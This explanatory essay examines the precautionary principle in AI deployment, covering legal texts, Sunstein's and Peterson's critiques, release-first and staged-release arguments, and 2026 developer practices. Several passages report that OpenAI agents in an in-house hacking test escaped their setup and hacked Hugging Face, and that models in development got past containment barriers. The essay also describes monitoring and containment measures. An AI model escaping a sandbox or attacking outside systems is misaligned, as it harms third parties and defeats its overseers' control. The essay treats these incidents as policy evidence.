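# The precautionary principle in AI deployment: small, reversible, monitored steps and public participation

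## What the precautionary principle says and where it applies in AI

Under the precautionary principle, when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against it. The principle comes from environmental law. The OECD, in *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, traces it to West Germany's Clean Air Act of 1970 and a Swedish act of 1969. The Swedish act allowed authorities to restrict an activity because of a risk that was not too remote, without first showing that damage would occur. Governments later adopted the principle in treaties and applied it to public health and consumer safety.

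In artificial intelligence, the principle applies mainly to *deployment*, which means using an AI system outside its tests, whether inside the company that built it, with selected users or with the public. People who apply the principle to deployment usually want developers to proceed in small, reversible steps, monitor each step for harm, and involve the people the system affects. Others think this is far too cautious, or not nearly cautious enough.

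A hypothetical case shows why they disagree. A company must decide whether to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. Its tests show that the model can help with some kinds of cyberattack, but nobody can work out from them how many more attacks would follow a release or how much worse the attacks would be. If the company waits, people who would use the model to find and repair flaws go without it, and attackers may get a similar tool from a competitor in the meantime.

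### Risk and uncertainty

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, use the same gap in knowledge about cyberattacks to distinguish risk from uncertainty, which people conflate in everyday speech. *Risk* is a possible harm whose likelihood and severity somebody can estimate. *Uncertainty* means that one or both of those estimates are missing or unreliable. Frank Knight made the distinction famous in economics with *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), and it matters because the standard tools of safety regulation need both estimates. Suppose a safeguard costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L from p to q. By the ordinary calculation, it is worth buying when (p − q) × L is greater than C. The company with the cyber model doesn't know p or q, and knows little more about L.

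Régis and colleagues give several reasons for the blanks: the historical record is short, the models change quickly, and a model's behaviour in controlled evaluations does not always predict its behaviour in use. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* points out that a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk calculations obsolete. *Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, takes a more radical view. It argues that risk management suits older, rule-based AI, whose engineers worked towards precision, but not generative models, which tend towards endless variety and therefore need a different kind of regulation.

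That seems too sweeping. Whether a deployment involves risk or uncertainty depends on the system, the use and the kind of harm together. An insurer that uses a generative model to sort incoming mail, for example, can measure the error rate within weeks and treat the model's mistakes as risk in the ordinary sense. The OECD draws the boundary of the precautionary principle in much the same place, holding that ordinary prevention is enough where somebody can quantify the risk.

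Some people think analysts could estimate more of the unknowns than they have. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This is a good answer to anyone who uses uncertainty as an excuse not to calculate at all. But a costed scenario mainly supplies L, the size of the loss. The probability of the scenario remains a judgement, and an insurer has little to base it on for a kind of attack that has never happened.

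The *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, which three researchers wrote with the support of the Montreal AI institute Mila, takes the other approach and covers what a government can do without the numbers. As Régis and colleagues present it, the guide proposes spending less effort on predicting probabilities to find the best policy, and more on making society resilient. Governments would reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far a harm can spread, and preserve their capacity to adapt as they learn. In the cyber case, that could mean repairing old hospital software, separating networks so that one break-in does not lead to fifty, and keeping the power to narrow access to the model later. Such measures are attractive when nobody knows p because they help across a wide range of its values, but they do not settle whether the company should release its model next month.

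Policymakers face what Régis and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They can either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late to prevent harm. Use of AI grows while they wait. In OECD countries, the share of firms using it rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

### Three texts of the principle

The OECD notes that scholars have counted at least 19 definitions of the precautionary principle, and that none is generally accepted. But most have the same three parts: a threat of harm, a state of knowledge about that threat, and a response. Changing any one part produces a different rule.

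Three texts show how much versions of the precautionary principle differ. The most widely cited version, which governments adopted, is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In January 1998, a group of 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists agreed on a far more demanding version at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The third text, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), is guidance for officials.

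| Text | Threat of harm | State of knowledge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Lack of full scientific certainty | States may not use that lack as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures |
| SEHN, Wingspread Statement | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment | Some links of cause and effect still unproven | Take precautionary measures; the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof |
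| European Commission, Communication | Potentially dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | A scientific evaluation that cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty | Anything from a ban to a research programme, or no measure at all, under six conditions |

Principle 15 bars governments from postponing protection solely because the science is unsettled. They may still postpone it because a measure costs too much or because they lack the means, since states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

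The Wingspread group dropped the requirement that the harm be serious, and turned the prohibition into a duty to act. It also wrote participation into the rule itself, requiring an open, informed and democratic process that includes potentially affected parties and examines the full range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The governments at Rio had also endorsed public participation, but in a separate article, Principle 10. The Wingspread participants included campaigners, academics, a farmer and a trade unionist, and none was listed under a company's name. Their statement was not binding, and its influence came from people who liked it.

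The Commission's text is detailed because it was written for administrators whose decisions a court might review. Officials must first identify the potentially negative effects and obtain a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. Precaution applies only if that evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain. The Commission calls the choice of response an "eminently political decision" about how much risk a society will accept. Any measure officials choose must be proportional, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures, open to review, and based on an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. It must also be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

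Three of these conditions matter most when the text is applied to AI. *Proportionality* means fitting the measure to the level of protection that society has chosen, without aiming at zero risk. The Commission accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but wants officials to consider milder ones such as tighter controls, provisional limits or reduced exposure. Giving the cyber model only to people who defend networks would reduce exposure. *Review* means that a measure lasts as long as the evidence is inadequate and the risk too high, rather than for a fixed period, and that research continues meanwhile. A moratorium during which nobody studies the problem would therefore fail this condition. *Responsibility for evidence* means that a specific party must do that research, and the Commission is willing in some cases to assign the duty to the producer.

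The Communication has many critics. According to the OECD's summary of their complaints, the Commission never specified how much scientific evidence is enough to trigger precaution, and it did not address cases where protecting against one risk creates another. Critics also say it assumed officials can easily reverse a precautionary decision when better findings arrive, although the stigma may stay with the technology. This is a serious objection to the argument that caution can always be relaxed later, because a restriction can also be hard to undo.

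Scope is also a problem, because the Commission wrote about the environment and human, animal and plant health, which do not obviously include cyberattacks, fraud, discrimination or loss of control over an AI system. The OECD observes that use of the principle outside environmental policy is contested. Applying it to AI means arguing by analogy, and although the analogy may well be good, it has no legal force.

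### Weak and strong precaution, and the burden of proof

*Weak precaution* permits protective action under uncertainty, while *strong precaution* requires it or requires the proponent of an activity to show first that it is safe. Principle 15 is weak, and so is the European Court of Justice's reasoning in 1998, when it upheld a ban on exports of British beef during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. The court held that European institutions "may take protective measures" without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk to health become fully apparent, wording that permits action but does not require it. The Wingspread Statement is strong because it both requires protective action and requires the proponent to show that the activity is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such rules, applied evenly, would forbid every course of action, including inaction.

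The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce evidence, either of harm (when it falls on critics or regulators) or of safety (when it falls on the developer or deployer). Whoever bears it also loses if the evidence cannot be had, and under uncertainty this second effect matters more. Critics of the cyber model cannot prove that its release will lead to serious attacks, and the company cannot prove that it won't. The allocation of the burden therefore decides the outcome by itself. The model is released if the critics bear the burden and withheld if the company does.

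Under European law, consumers and their associations must usually prove that a product already on the market is dangerous, according to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. The exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, which lawmakers treat as hazardous until the business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Until then, the authorities may approve them only for test purposes. For other products, the European Commission would shift the burden of proof case by case, but it refused to make this a general rule. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), reports that most experts do not think the principle in itself calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

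The precautionary principle alone does not imply that AI developers must prove their systems safe. That conclusion needs a separate argument, and the best one available is that developers have more information about their systems than anyone else. The developer has the model, the test results and the staff, while regulators and critics have only what it chooses to show them. If they must prove harm before anyone acts, harm that is hard to study from outside will escape attention. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues from history that calls for "evidence-based policy" delayed regulation and protected the industries concerned in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. It proposes making the search for evidence the first aim of regulation, through 15 specific goals.

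The generality of some AI models is an argument against fully reversing the burden of proof. A drug company tests a medicine for a stated condition at a stated dose. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, so a developer legally required to prove it safe for every use could never finish. But a regulator can split the burden by requiring the developer to produce evidence without barring release until that evidence is conclusive. The Commission's wording about responsibility for evidence allows this.

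### Where the preference for small, reversible steps comes from

The advice to proceed by small, reversible steps comes from a different line of thought, about how people can act sensibly when they cannot foresee the results. None of the three texts contains it.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave an early version of the argument for small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He opposed "utopian" engineering, which sets out to rebuild a whole society to a plan, and recommended *piecemeal engineering*, which alters one institution at a time. His examples included unemployment insurance and arbitration courts. If a reform of that size goes wrong, the damage is limited and the repair not very difficult. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he added that small reforms are easier to learn from. The piecemeal engineer compares the results he expected with the results he got, and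 avoids reforms so large and complex that he could no longer tell which cause had produced which effect. On this account, a small step is worth taking partly because its effects can be identified. For example, an employer can find out what an AI system did if it is introduced in one office where nothing else changes, but not if it is introduced everywhere during a reorganisation.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody can yet foresee its social effects. By the time those effects are plain, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that a British royal commission on the motor car, early in the twentieth century, had thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. *Do not only apply precaution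 afterwards*, by the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies technology and society, makes the same point about plastic, which is very hard to phase out because so many production chains now depend on it. The institute concludes that governments should use precaution to guide the design of a technology, and not only to protect against harm after it is sold.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and instead wanted decision-makers to keep technology correctable. That means preferring options whose errors come to light quickly, are cheap to correct, and do little damage in the meantime, even if those options perform somewhat worse. A hospital that adopts an AI system to read scans, for example, might keep enough radiologists in practice to go back to having them read the scans.

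The political scientist James C. Scott reached similar rules by studying failures. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about grand official schemes, such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian villagers, whose planners ignored what local people knew. At the end of the book, Scott advises planners to take small steps, observing after each one before planning the next, and to favour reversibility, plan on surprises and plan on human inventiveness. Planning on inventiveness means leaving people who join a project later room to improve the design, because they will know things its designers did not.

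Popper and Scott were writing about governments that could, in principle, choose to go slowly. An AI company with rivals is in a different position, and so is a regulator that sees only the finished product. Precaution also differs from taking small steps. The OECD cites the economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich for the view that precaution is about managing the wait for better scientific information. A small step can provide that information while keeping open a choice that one may want later (economists call the value of keeping it open *option value*). But if even the first step could cause very great harm, a cautious person may refuse to take it, however small it is.

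### Where precaution can act on an AI system

Releasing an AI system involves a series of separate decisions. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a 2023 guide for British policymakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and a partner institute, lists three stages at which policy can act: design and training, deployment, and longer-term diffusion through society. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, also records the stage at which each measure applies and who would carry it out. A finer division is useful for decisions about deployment.

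During training, the developer decides how large a run to start, on what data, and whether to interrupt it for tests. Abandoning the model at this stage wastes little besides money. Next, the company's staff and automated agents use the model internally, on real code and sometimes with real network connections. After that, the developer may give access to selected users, under terms that let it log what they do and cut them off. General release opens the system to any customer through an app or a programming interface. The developer can still withdraw the system, though customers may have built their work around it. If the developer publishes the model's *weights*, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and modify a copy, and the developer can no longer recall it.

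Precaution should begin before outsiders get access to an AI system, because even in-house tests can harm third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in-house when the agents escaped the test setup and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*). Regulators and the public can see least of what happens at the earliest stages, so precaution there depends either on the developer's own restraint or on rules that require it to let others look.

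The company with the cyber model can therefore move to the next stage, stay where it is or go back, rather than choosing only between release and no release. It can also decide in advance what evidence would justify each move. People who agree that the harm is plausible and its probability unknown still disagree about who should decide and how cautiously.

Some people think developers should release AI systems first and correct harms as they appear, because use exposes faults that tests miss and delay withholds benefits. Others favour gradual release at a pace the developers set, with access widened according to what they learned from the previous step. A third group would require companies to show that a system meets a legal safety standard before they deploy it, as the EU AI Act does for certain uses. Some go further and want developers to stop building more capable systems until there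 is agreement that they can do so safely. Another view is that the communities affected by a system should have a say in whether and how it is used, and that companies, regulators and experts should not set the level of caution alone.

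## The case for releasing first and correcting harm as it appears

Most people who want developers to release first accept that AI can cause harm. They think that testing will miss many of its harms, that people can correct most of those harms once they appear, and that holding a system back also harms people, though these people are harder to see. They accept that precaution may be right in a particular case, but not as the default. The best-known argument against that default predates today's AI and comes from Cass Sunstein, who did not oppose regulation in general.

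### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent because every option carries risks, including the cautious ones. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), an earlier article of his, set out the steps of the argument. He criticizes strong precaution, which he takes to require regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He allows its defenders a minimum test of scientific plausibility, so that one person's far-fetched theory cannot trigger regulation.

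Sunstein then argues that regulation can remove a benefit that would have saved lives, as when years of testing keep a good medicine from people who need it. It can also push people towards something worse. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and leave people digging private wells with even more arsenic in them. These dangers only have to be plausible for the argument to work, because that is all strong precaution requires of the dangers it guards against. The principle therefore forbids both the activity and its regulation.

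The company with the cyber model is in this position. Releasing the model could lead to attacks on hospitals, and withholding it could leave hospitals less well defended. Giving it only to defenders would not eliminate the risk of attacks, since one of them might leak it.

Sunstein claims that strong precaution gives no answer at all, which is different from the familiar complaint that caution costs too much. By his account, the arsenic limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives a year, and people can argue about whether that is worth the money.

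Sunstein argues that so many people find the precautionary principle useful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, tend to trust nature more than new technology, and overlook the side effects of regulation. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project on the psychology of moral decisions, applies this explanation to AI but also finds a similar bias in the other direction, because a company can easily picture the profit from selling its product now, while a disaster years away is abstract. These biases therefore don't show which side is misjudging AI.

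### Peterson's proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2006) used a formal proof in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* to argue that a precautionary rule for choosing between acts contradicts other rules that a rational person should also accept. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out the proof's premises in ordinary words.

The precautionary premise is mild. It applies when two acts could each lead to an equally terrible outcome, which Peterson calls fatal, and the danger is not negligible. If one act is sufficiently more likely to end that way, the premise requires choosing the other. The Archimedean condition is the premise that causes the trouble. It holds that when an act becomes less likely to bring a large ordinary benefit and more likely to bring a smaller one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for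 the loss. In this example, adapted from Boyer-Kassem, only the worst outcome is fatal.

| Value of the outcome | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 (fatal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under policy A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Probability under policy B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Compared with A, policy B moves ten percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the next best, which loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. It also moves ten points from the worst outcome to the next worst, which gains 0.5. The changes cancel out, so A and B are equally good. But the fatal outcome is more likely under A, so the precautionary premise implies that B is better, which is a contradiction. Peterson's proof uses rough likelihoods instead of percentages and adds two standard conditions: that preferences are complete and consistent, and that nobody prefers an act to an alternative that does at least as well whatever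 happens.

Boyer-Kassem rejects some of the proof's premises but does not dispute its logic. The Archimedean condition assumes that ordinary benefits and fatal outcomes can be traded off against each other, which a defender of precaution may well deny. The precautionary premise considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. The proof also needs a list of possible outcomes, although many people think precaution matters most when nobody can make one, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Peterson (2017) defended the theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, but Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained the objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

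Rejecting the Archimedean condition means that no ordinary benefit can ever make up for a noticeable increase in the risk of death, so a town would not be allowed to open a swimming pool. That makes the condition hard to reject for everyday deaths, though much easier for human extinction. For AI, the better objection is the one about unlisted outcomes, because developers of general-purpose models regularly discover uses and failures they had not thought of. Peterson's proof also leaves much of the precautionary principle intact. According to Boyer-Kassem, Peterson accepts that the principle can guide what people believe or constrain how they make decisions, and Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is such a constraint.

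### Two replies

The simplest reply to Sunstein is that his argument does not apply to weak precaution, and he agrees. He calls the weak versions unobjectionable and the European Commission's 2000 guidance generally quite sensible. Weak precaution only permits action, so it cannot forbid every option. Critics call it trivial because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking care, but Sunstein cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until scientists were sure of the problem. The reply therefore succeeds, though weak precaution leaves the company with the cyber model free to do almost anything. Sunstein suggests making it more useful by matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction.

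In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more ambitious reply on behalf of strong precaution, though he agrees that several earlier defences fail. One is to disregard dangers below a fixed threshold of evidence, but the harm from a regulation can cross that threshold too. Another is that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, but regulation can itself do harm.

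Steel's solution is to make precaution proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. One version of the principle restricts any activity that could, on scientifically plausible grounds, lead to catastrophe. In the cyber case, it would restrict release. If withholding the model altogether could also plausibly lead to catastrophe, by leaving hospitals undefended, a total ban fails the consistency test. Giving access to vetted defenders may pass, provided that leaks from them could not plausibly lead to catastrophe too. If two forms of limited access pass, the company should choose the less costly one.

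This defeats the charge that strong precaution must forbid everything. But the verdict now depends on which routes to catastrophe count as plausible, and AI experts disagree about that. Steel accepts that where the dangers on both sides are equally plausible, no version of the principle can consistently recommend a precaution, so the principle supports none. Sunstein's argument still supports a good rule, that the harms of a restriction should be held to the same standard of evidence as the harms of a release.

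### Permissionless innovation

Sunstein wants regulators to consider more of the risks, while Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, wants them to allow innovation by default. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with other problems as they arise. His main reason is that people learn by trial and error, which a society can't do if it plans around the worst cases, so it never discovers how much it could have gained.

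Thierer's rule puts the burden of proof on critics. This is its weak point for frontier AI, because the developer holds most of the evidence critics would need.

A related slogan is the *innovation principle*. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes its meaning in the AI debate as promoting development with as little regulation as possible. It has a milder meaning in Brussels, where a group of chief executives asked the EU in 2013 to assess the effect on innovation whenever it considers precautionary laws. This version adds little to the Commission's existing condition about costs and benefits.

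Supporters of permissionless innovation also say that precaution protects companies already in the market. A safety review that costs every applicant $5 million would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but it would keep a start-up with ten employees from applying. Established firms may also invoke precaution to block competitors. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked it against American competitors growing genetically modified crops, and AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) likewise warns that the principle can justify protectionism. This objection is sound against a flat requirement on all developers, but weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, who are the incumbents.

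### Putting a number on delay

The best-known attempt to estimate the deaths caused by delaying an AI system concerns self-driving cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, compares two policies for American roads. One allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only once they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves simulated road deaths under hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and how widely people would use them. Releasing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of these simulations, and in some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

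That loss is modelled rather than measured, and the comparison assumes cars that are already safer than human drivers, which a regulator would have to establish before allowing them. Self-driving cars are also unusually easy to model because crashes are easy to count and human drivers provide a baseline, which the cyber model lacks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists often grouped with the opponents of precaution, say there is no reliable way to quantify the benefits lost when a policy restricts access to AI. If they are right, claims about enormous losses from delay need the same scepticism as claims about enormous harms from release.

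### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are also sceptical of precaution, but for different reasons from Thierer's. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world as profoundly as electricity did, but over decades. A new capability affects people only after someone has built a product with it and organisations have changed how they work. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to get much productivity out of electric power because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Safety concerns slow adoption further. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

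If adoption is slow, society has time to notice harm and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that adoption would stay slow in high-consequence tasks, but Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators can safeguard against the risks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the comparison with electricity altogether. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and will soon overcome the limits on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely. AI can also cause harm before anyone adopts it. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were still in an in-house test.

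Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this last point. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they write that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. Like the Mila guide for policymakers, they favour making society more resilient. For example, schools, hospitals and power companies would get help finding flaws in their own software, and makers of synthetic DNA would screen orders more carefully.

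Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think it would delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, since others soon match the leading models, and that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to maintain it. It would also concentrate the market, so that one flaw in a widely used model could expose everyone who had built on it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who takes catastrophic misuse very seriously, comes to a similar conclusion. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that a strict regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

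The case for releasing first is compatible with regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that precaution is sometimes warranted, but needs a stronger justification because it restricts people before anyone has shown harm. They support transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, and they call the choice between regulation and adoption "a false tradeoff". They also want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding research on how people misuse AI and requiring companies to report failures. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

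Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience requires many agencies to spend money and work together, and that the US government has not done much of either. A release-first policy that relies on unfunded resilience offers no more protection than one without it.

### What would correct the harm

People who reject prior approval still need some way to make developers fix what goes wrong, such as liability, which lets injured people sue. In its report calling risk management unsuited to generative AI, AEI accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and would rely on redress, insurance and rules for specific uses. Liability works well when the cause of harm is clear, but a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, or which one.

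Narayanan and Kapoor also point to sector regulators. Their favourite example is self-driving cars, where Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader in safety, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They credit light regulation backed by the constant threat of losing a licence. However, a regulator can take away a licence only if the company needed one to operate. The example therefore supports flexible oversight by people who know the industry, rather than permissionless innovation.

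Regulators and courts also have to learn about harm before they can correct it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it misses failures that journalists do not find or do not consider newsworthy. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want laws that require companies to report them.

Finally, customers can abandon a product that hurts them. This put pressure on the car companies because everyone can see a crash and find out which company made the car. It has put much less pressure on social media companies because researchers still dispute how their products affect users. It doesn't protect people who never chose the product, such as the patients of the hospital that lost its records.

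These remedies mostly take effect after someone has suffered, so they assume that people can repair most harm, or at least bear it, while the developer fixes or withdraws the system. Asbestos shows how that assumption can fail. By the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Supporters of gradual release also assume that most harm is repairable, but they disagree with supporters of releasing first about how many people a developer should expose while it finds out.

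## The case for gradual release paced by developers

Supporters of gradual release agree that people learn most about an AI system by using it, but want developers to begin with a few users and add more as they learn. The company with the cyber model might start with thirty organisations that defend networks, see what they do with it, improve the safeguards, and only then consider other customers. The company would decide when to take each step, because it knows the model best and can react fastest.

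One argument for gradual release is that tests cover only the dangers the testers thought of. OpenAI gave an example in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It had prepared for people to write political disinformation with its GPT-3 model, but when it looked at what customers were doing, the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products.

The other argument, made by OpenAI's chief executive in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), is that society needs time to "contend with each successive level of AI capability". Teachers, for example, could not rethink homework until they had seen how ChatGPT affected it. A series of modest improvements gives them several chances to adjust.

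These arguments can conflict, because finding faults is a reason to keep the first group of users small, while helping society adapt is a reason to let many people see each model early. If thirty security teams have the cyber model, its developer learns a lot about it, but hospital managers elsewhere learn almost nothing.

Altman also promises to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax constraints as evidence comes in. This resembles the European Commission's idea of a provisional measure, except that the company decides what counts as evidence.

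### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

The practice goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published the weights of a version less than a tenth the size, followed by larger ones in May and August. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and published their own copy.

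Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credits it with leading OpenAI to *iterative deployment*, its name for releasing successive models gradually and learning from each. The episode is weak evidence for the method because nothing much went wrong, so nobody found out whether the staged release would have caught a serious problem in time. It does show that a false alarm can do little harm, since the public waited nine months for a model that few people needed urgently.

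With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights private and let selected customers use the model over the internet, then dropped the waiting list in late 2021. OpenAI could not undo any step of the GPT-2 release, but with GPT-3 it could cut off a customer who misused the model or narrow access for everyone.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic faced much the same decision as the company with the cyber model. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, rather than offering it to the public.

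Outsiders disagreed about how large the danger was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model had become much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws to repair them, while attackers must also exploit them. If Epoch AI is right, the model improved most clearly at the skill attackers need more, which is a good reason to have kept it away from them.

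On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had limited who could use its models' strongest hacking abilities in April, and the June safeguards restricted what general users could do with them. The company could still withdraw the model, an option that was used when Fable 5 was later suspended.

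In April, Anthropic decided whom to admit, and in June it decided that the safeguards were good enough. In between, it could learn how defenders use such a model, but much less about attackers, because it had admitted only trusted users. Starting this way has the same weakness whenever misuse is the main worry. A developer can pay experts to simulate attacks, but the safeguards aren't tested against the full range of real attackers until the public gets access.

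Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter post *AI* that by the end of November, Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it could improve its classifiers, the programs that screen requests for misuse. This fits the developers' claim that they learn from each release and adjust. It also means Anthropic wanted better safeguards five months after judging the existing ones sufficient for Fable 5.

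### Reviews and pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI now begins staging well before outsiders get access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, use by staff and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

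During research, OpenAI runs the model in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Monitors track everything it does, and OpenAI has teams of models try to break out to find weak points. Before employees may use the model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further tests and examines the alerts from staff use. Outside parties also test its most capable models and their protections against misuse.

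Staff use therefore works as a pilot in which the company's own employees and systems bear much of the risk. This seems fairer than starting with the public, who get no say. But staff use doesn't completely protect outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

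When a model reaches a threshold, its developer must add safeguards but can still release it. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity, as EconoTimes reported, and released both in November 2026. Whether the releases were cautious depends entirely on how good the safeguards were.

OpenAI also paused twice in 2026, both times after models under development had got past barriers meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the first pause on 18 August, and also cited early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it had stopped *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Meanwhile it strengthened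 its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. During the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

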